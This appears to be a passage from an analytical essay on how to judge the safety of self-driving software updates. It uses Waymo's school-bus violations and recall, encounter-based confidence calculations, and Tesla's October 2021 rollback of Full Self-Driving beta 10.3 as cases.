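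NHTSA's statement about the majority of incidents doesn't show whether the violation rate rose or fell, because the faulty release had been widespread for only about two months when Waymo completed the remedy, and almost a year has passed since then. The table uses invented numbers, with 20 violations before the remedy and 30 after.

| Stopped buses met before | Stopped buses met after | Violations per 1,000 before | Violations per 1,000 after |
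|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 15,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

In every row, 60% of the violations come after the remedy, but the rate falls by three-quarters in the first row and rises by half in the last. The search for violations also changed, since Austin began reviewing footage for Waymo vehicles only after the Atlanta case. Other districts may have started later or not at all, so the count for the earlier period may be missing more violations.

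Waymo's figure has the same weakness. The period without citations includes the summer holidays, when there are few school buses to pass. The number of citations also depends on which buses carry cameras and what the police do with the footage. Violations don't always lead to citations either. Waymo's recall report lists an event on 22 September 2025 as the first caused by the fault, and that event did not lead to one.

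In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had met a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident. It also asked for the version numbers before and after every relevant change. With those answers, investigators could calculate an incident rate for each version.

By the same reasoning as for failure-free miles, showing with 95% confidence that a version passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses takes *n* encounters without a violation, where:

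0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

The company therefore needs 2,995 encounters. One violation raises the requirement to about 4,740.

This is a far smaller task than showing a low death rate. Waymo has spoken of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Education Week. If 2,000 of those each week involved a stopped bus with its signals on, the fleet would reach 2,995 such encounters in about a week and a half. Twenty school weeks would give 40,000 encounters, and if none involved a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate would be about one in 13,000. Waymo could therefore make a strong case for its current software by publishing the number of encounters and violations for each version.

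The encounters must also be independent. If 30 vehicles pass the same bus at the same stop every morning for 100 school days, they log 3,000 encounters, but with little variety in the road, the light or the angle of approach. Such a sample could leave out the side street that mattered in Atlanta.

Comparisons with human drivers are also poorly founded. Koopman divides 24 violations in Austin by an estimated 200 Waymo vehicles and gets 12%, against roughly 1% for human drivers. School Transportation News puts the figures at one in four Waymo vehicles and one in 263 ordinary ones, a ratio of about 65. Both calculations divide by the number of vehicles instead of the number of encounters with school buses. A robotaxi that drives all day might meet ten times as many school buses as a private car, which would reduce the first ratio from about 12 to 1.2 and the second from 65 to 6.5. Waymo's claim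 to be better than human drivers can't be checked either without the rates behind it. The recall report mentions that Waymo's Safety Board looked at human rates but doesn't give them.

Koopman's point about repetition is stronger. An assistant police chief in Austin said about 98% of drivers who received a citation did not get a second one that semester. Waymo's vehicles kept passing buses after the company knew about the problem. The comparison isn't exact, because a fleet meets far more buses than one driver, but a company that can update every vehicle should be able to correct a known fault at least as reliably as a fine changes a driver's behaviour.

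The school bus case concerns updates that Waymo tested and released to its fleet, so it provides no direct evidence about online learning.

### Tesla's withdrawn update of October 2021

Tesla found out much sooner that an update was faulty four years earlier. On 23 October 2021, it began sending version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta, a trial version of its driver assistance software, to owners in an early-access programme. According to Tesla's recall report, owners soon reported false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. Communication between two computer chips was breaking down, which made the neural networks run irregularly and estimate the speed of other vehicles incorrectly.

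Tesla withdrew the version within about a day and temporarily returned cars to version 10.2. By 25 October, it was releasing a corrected version, 10.3.1. The recall covered 11,704 cars, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

Tesla's braking fault was easy to notice because every car had a driver who could feel the brakes come on for no reason, and it happened often enough to appear within hours among a limited group of owners. Waymo's problem was harder to notice because its vehicles passed school buses quietly, sometimes with nobody on board, and the people best placed to notice were outside the car. Rollback also suited Tesla's problem, because the update had introduced the fault and the same cars had been running version 10.2 until the day before.

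Tesla could also tell quickly whether the false braking had stopped, because drivers would have complained if it hadn't. But complaints would be a poor way to check whether a correction had also made the software miss real hazards, because most drivers wouldn't notice until they needed the car to brake.
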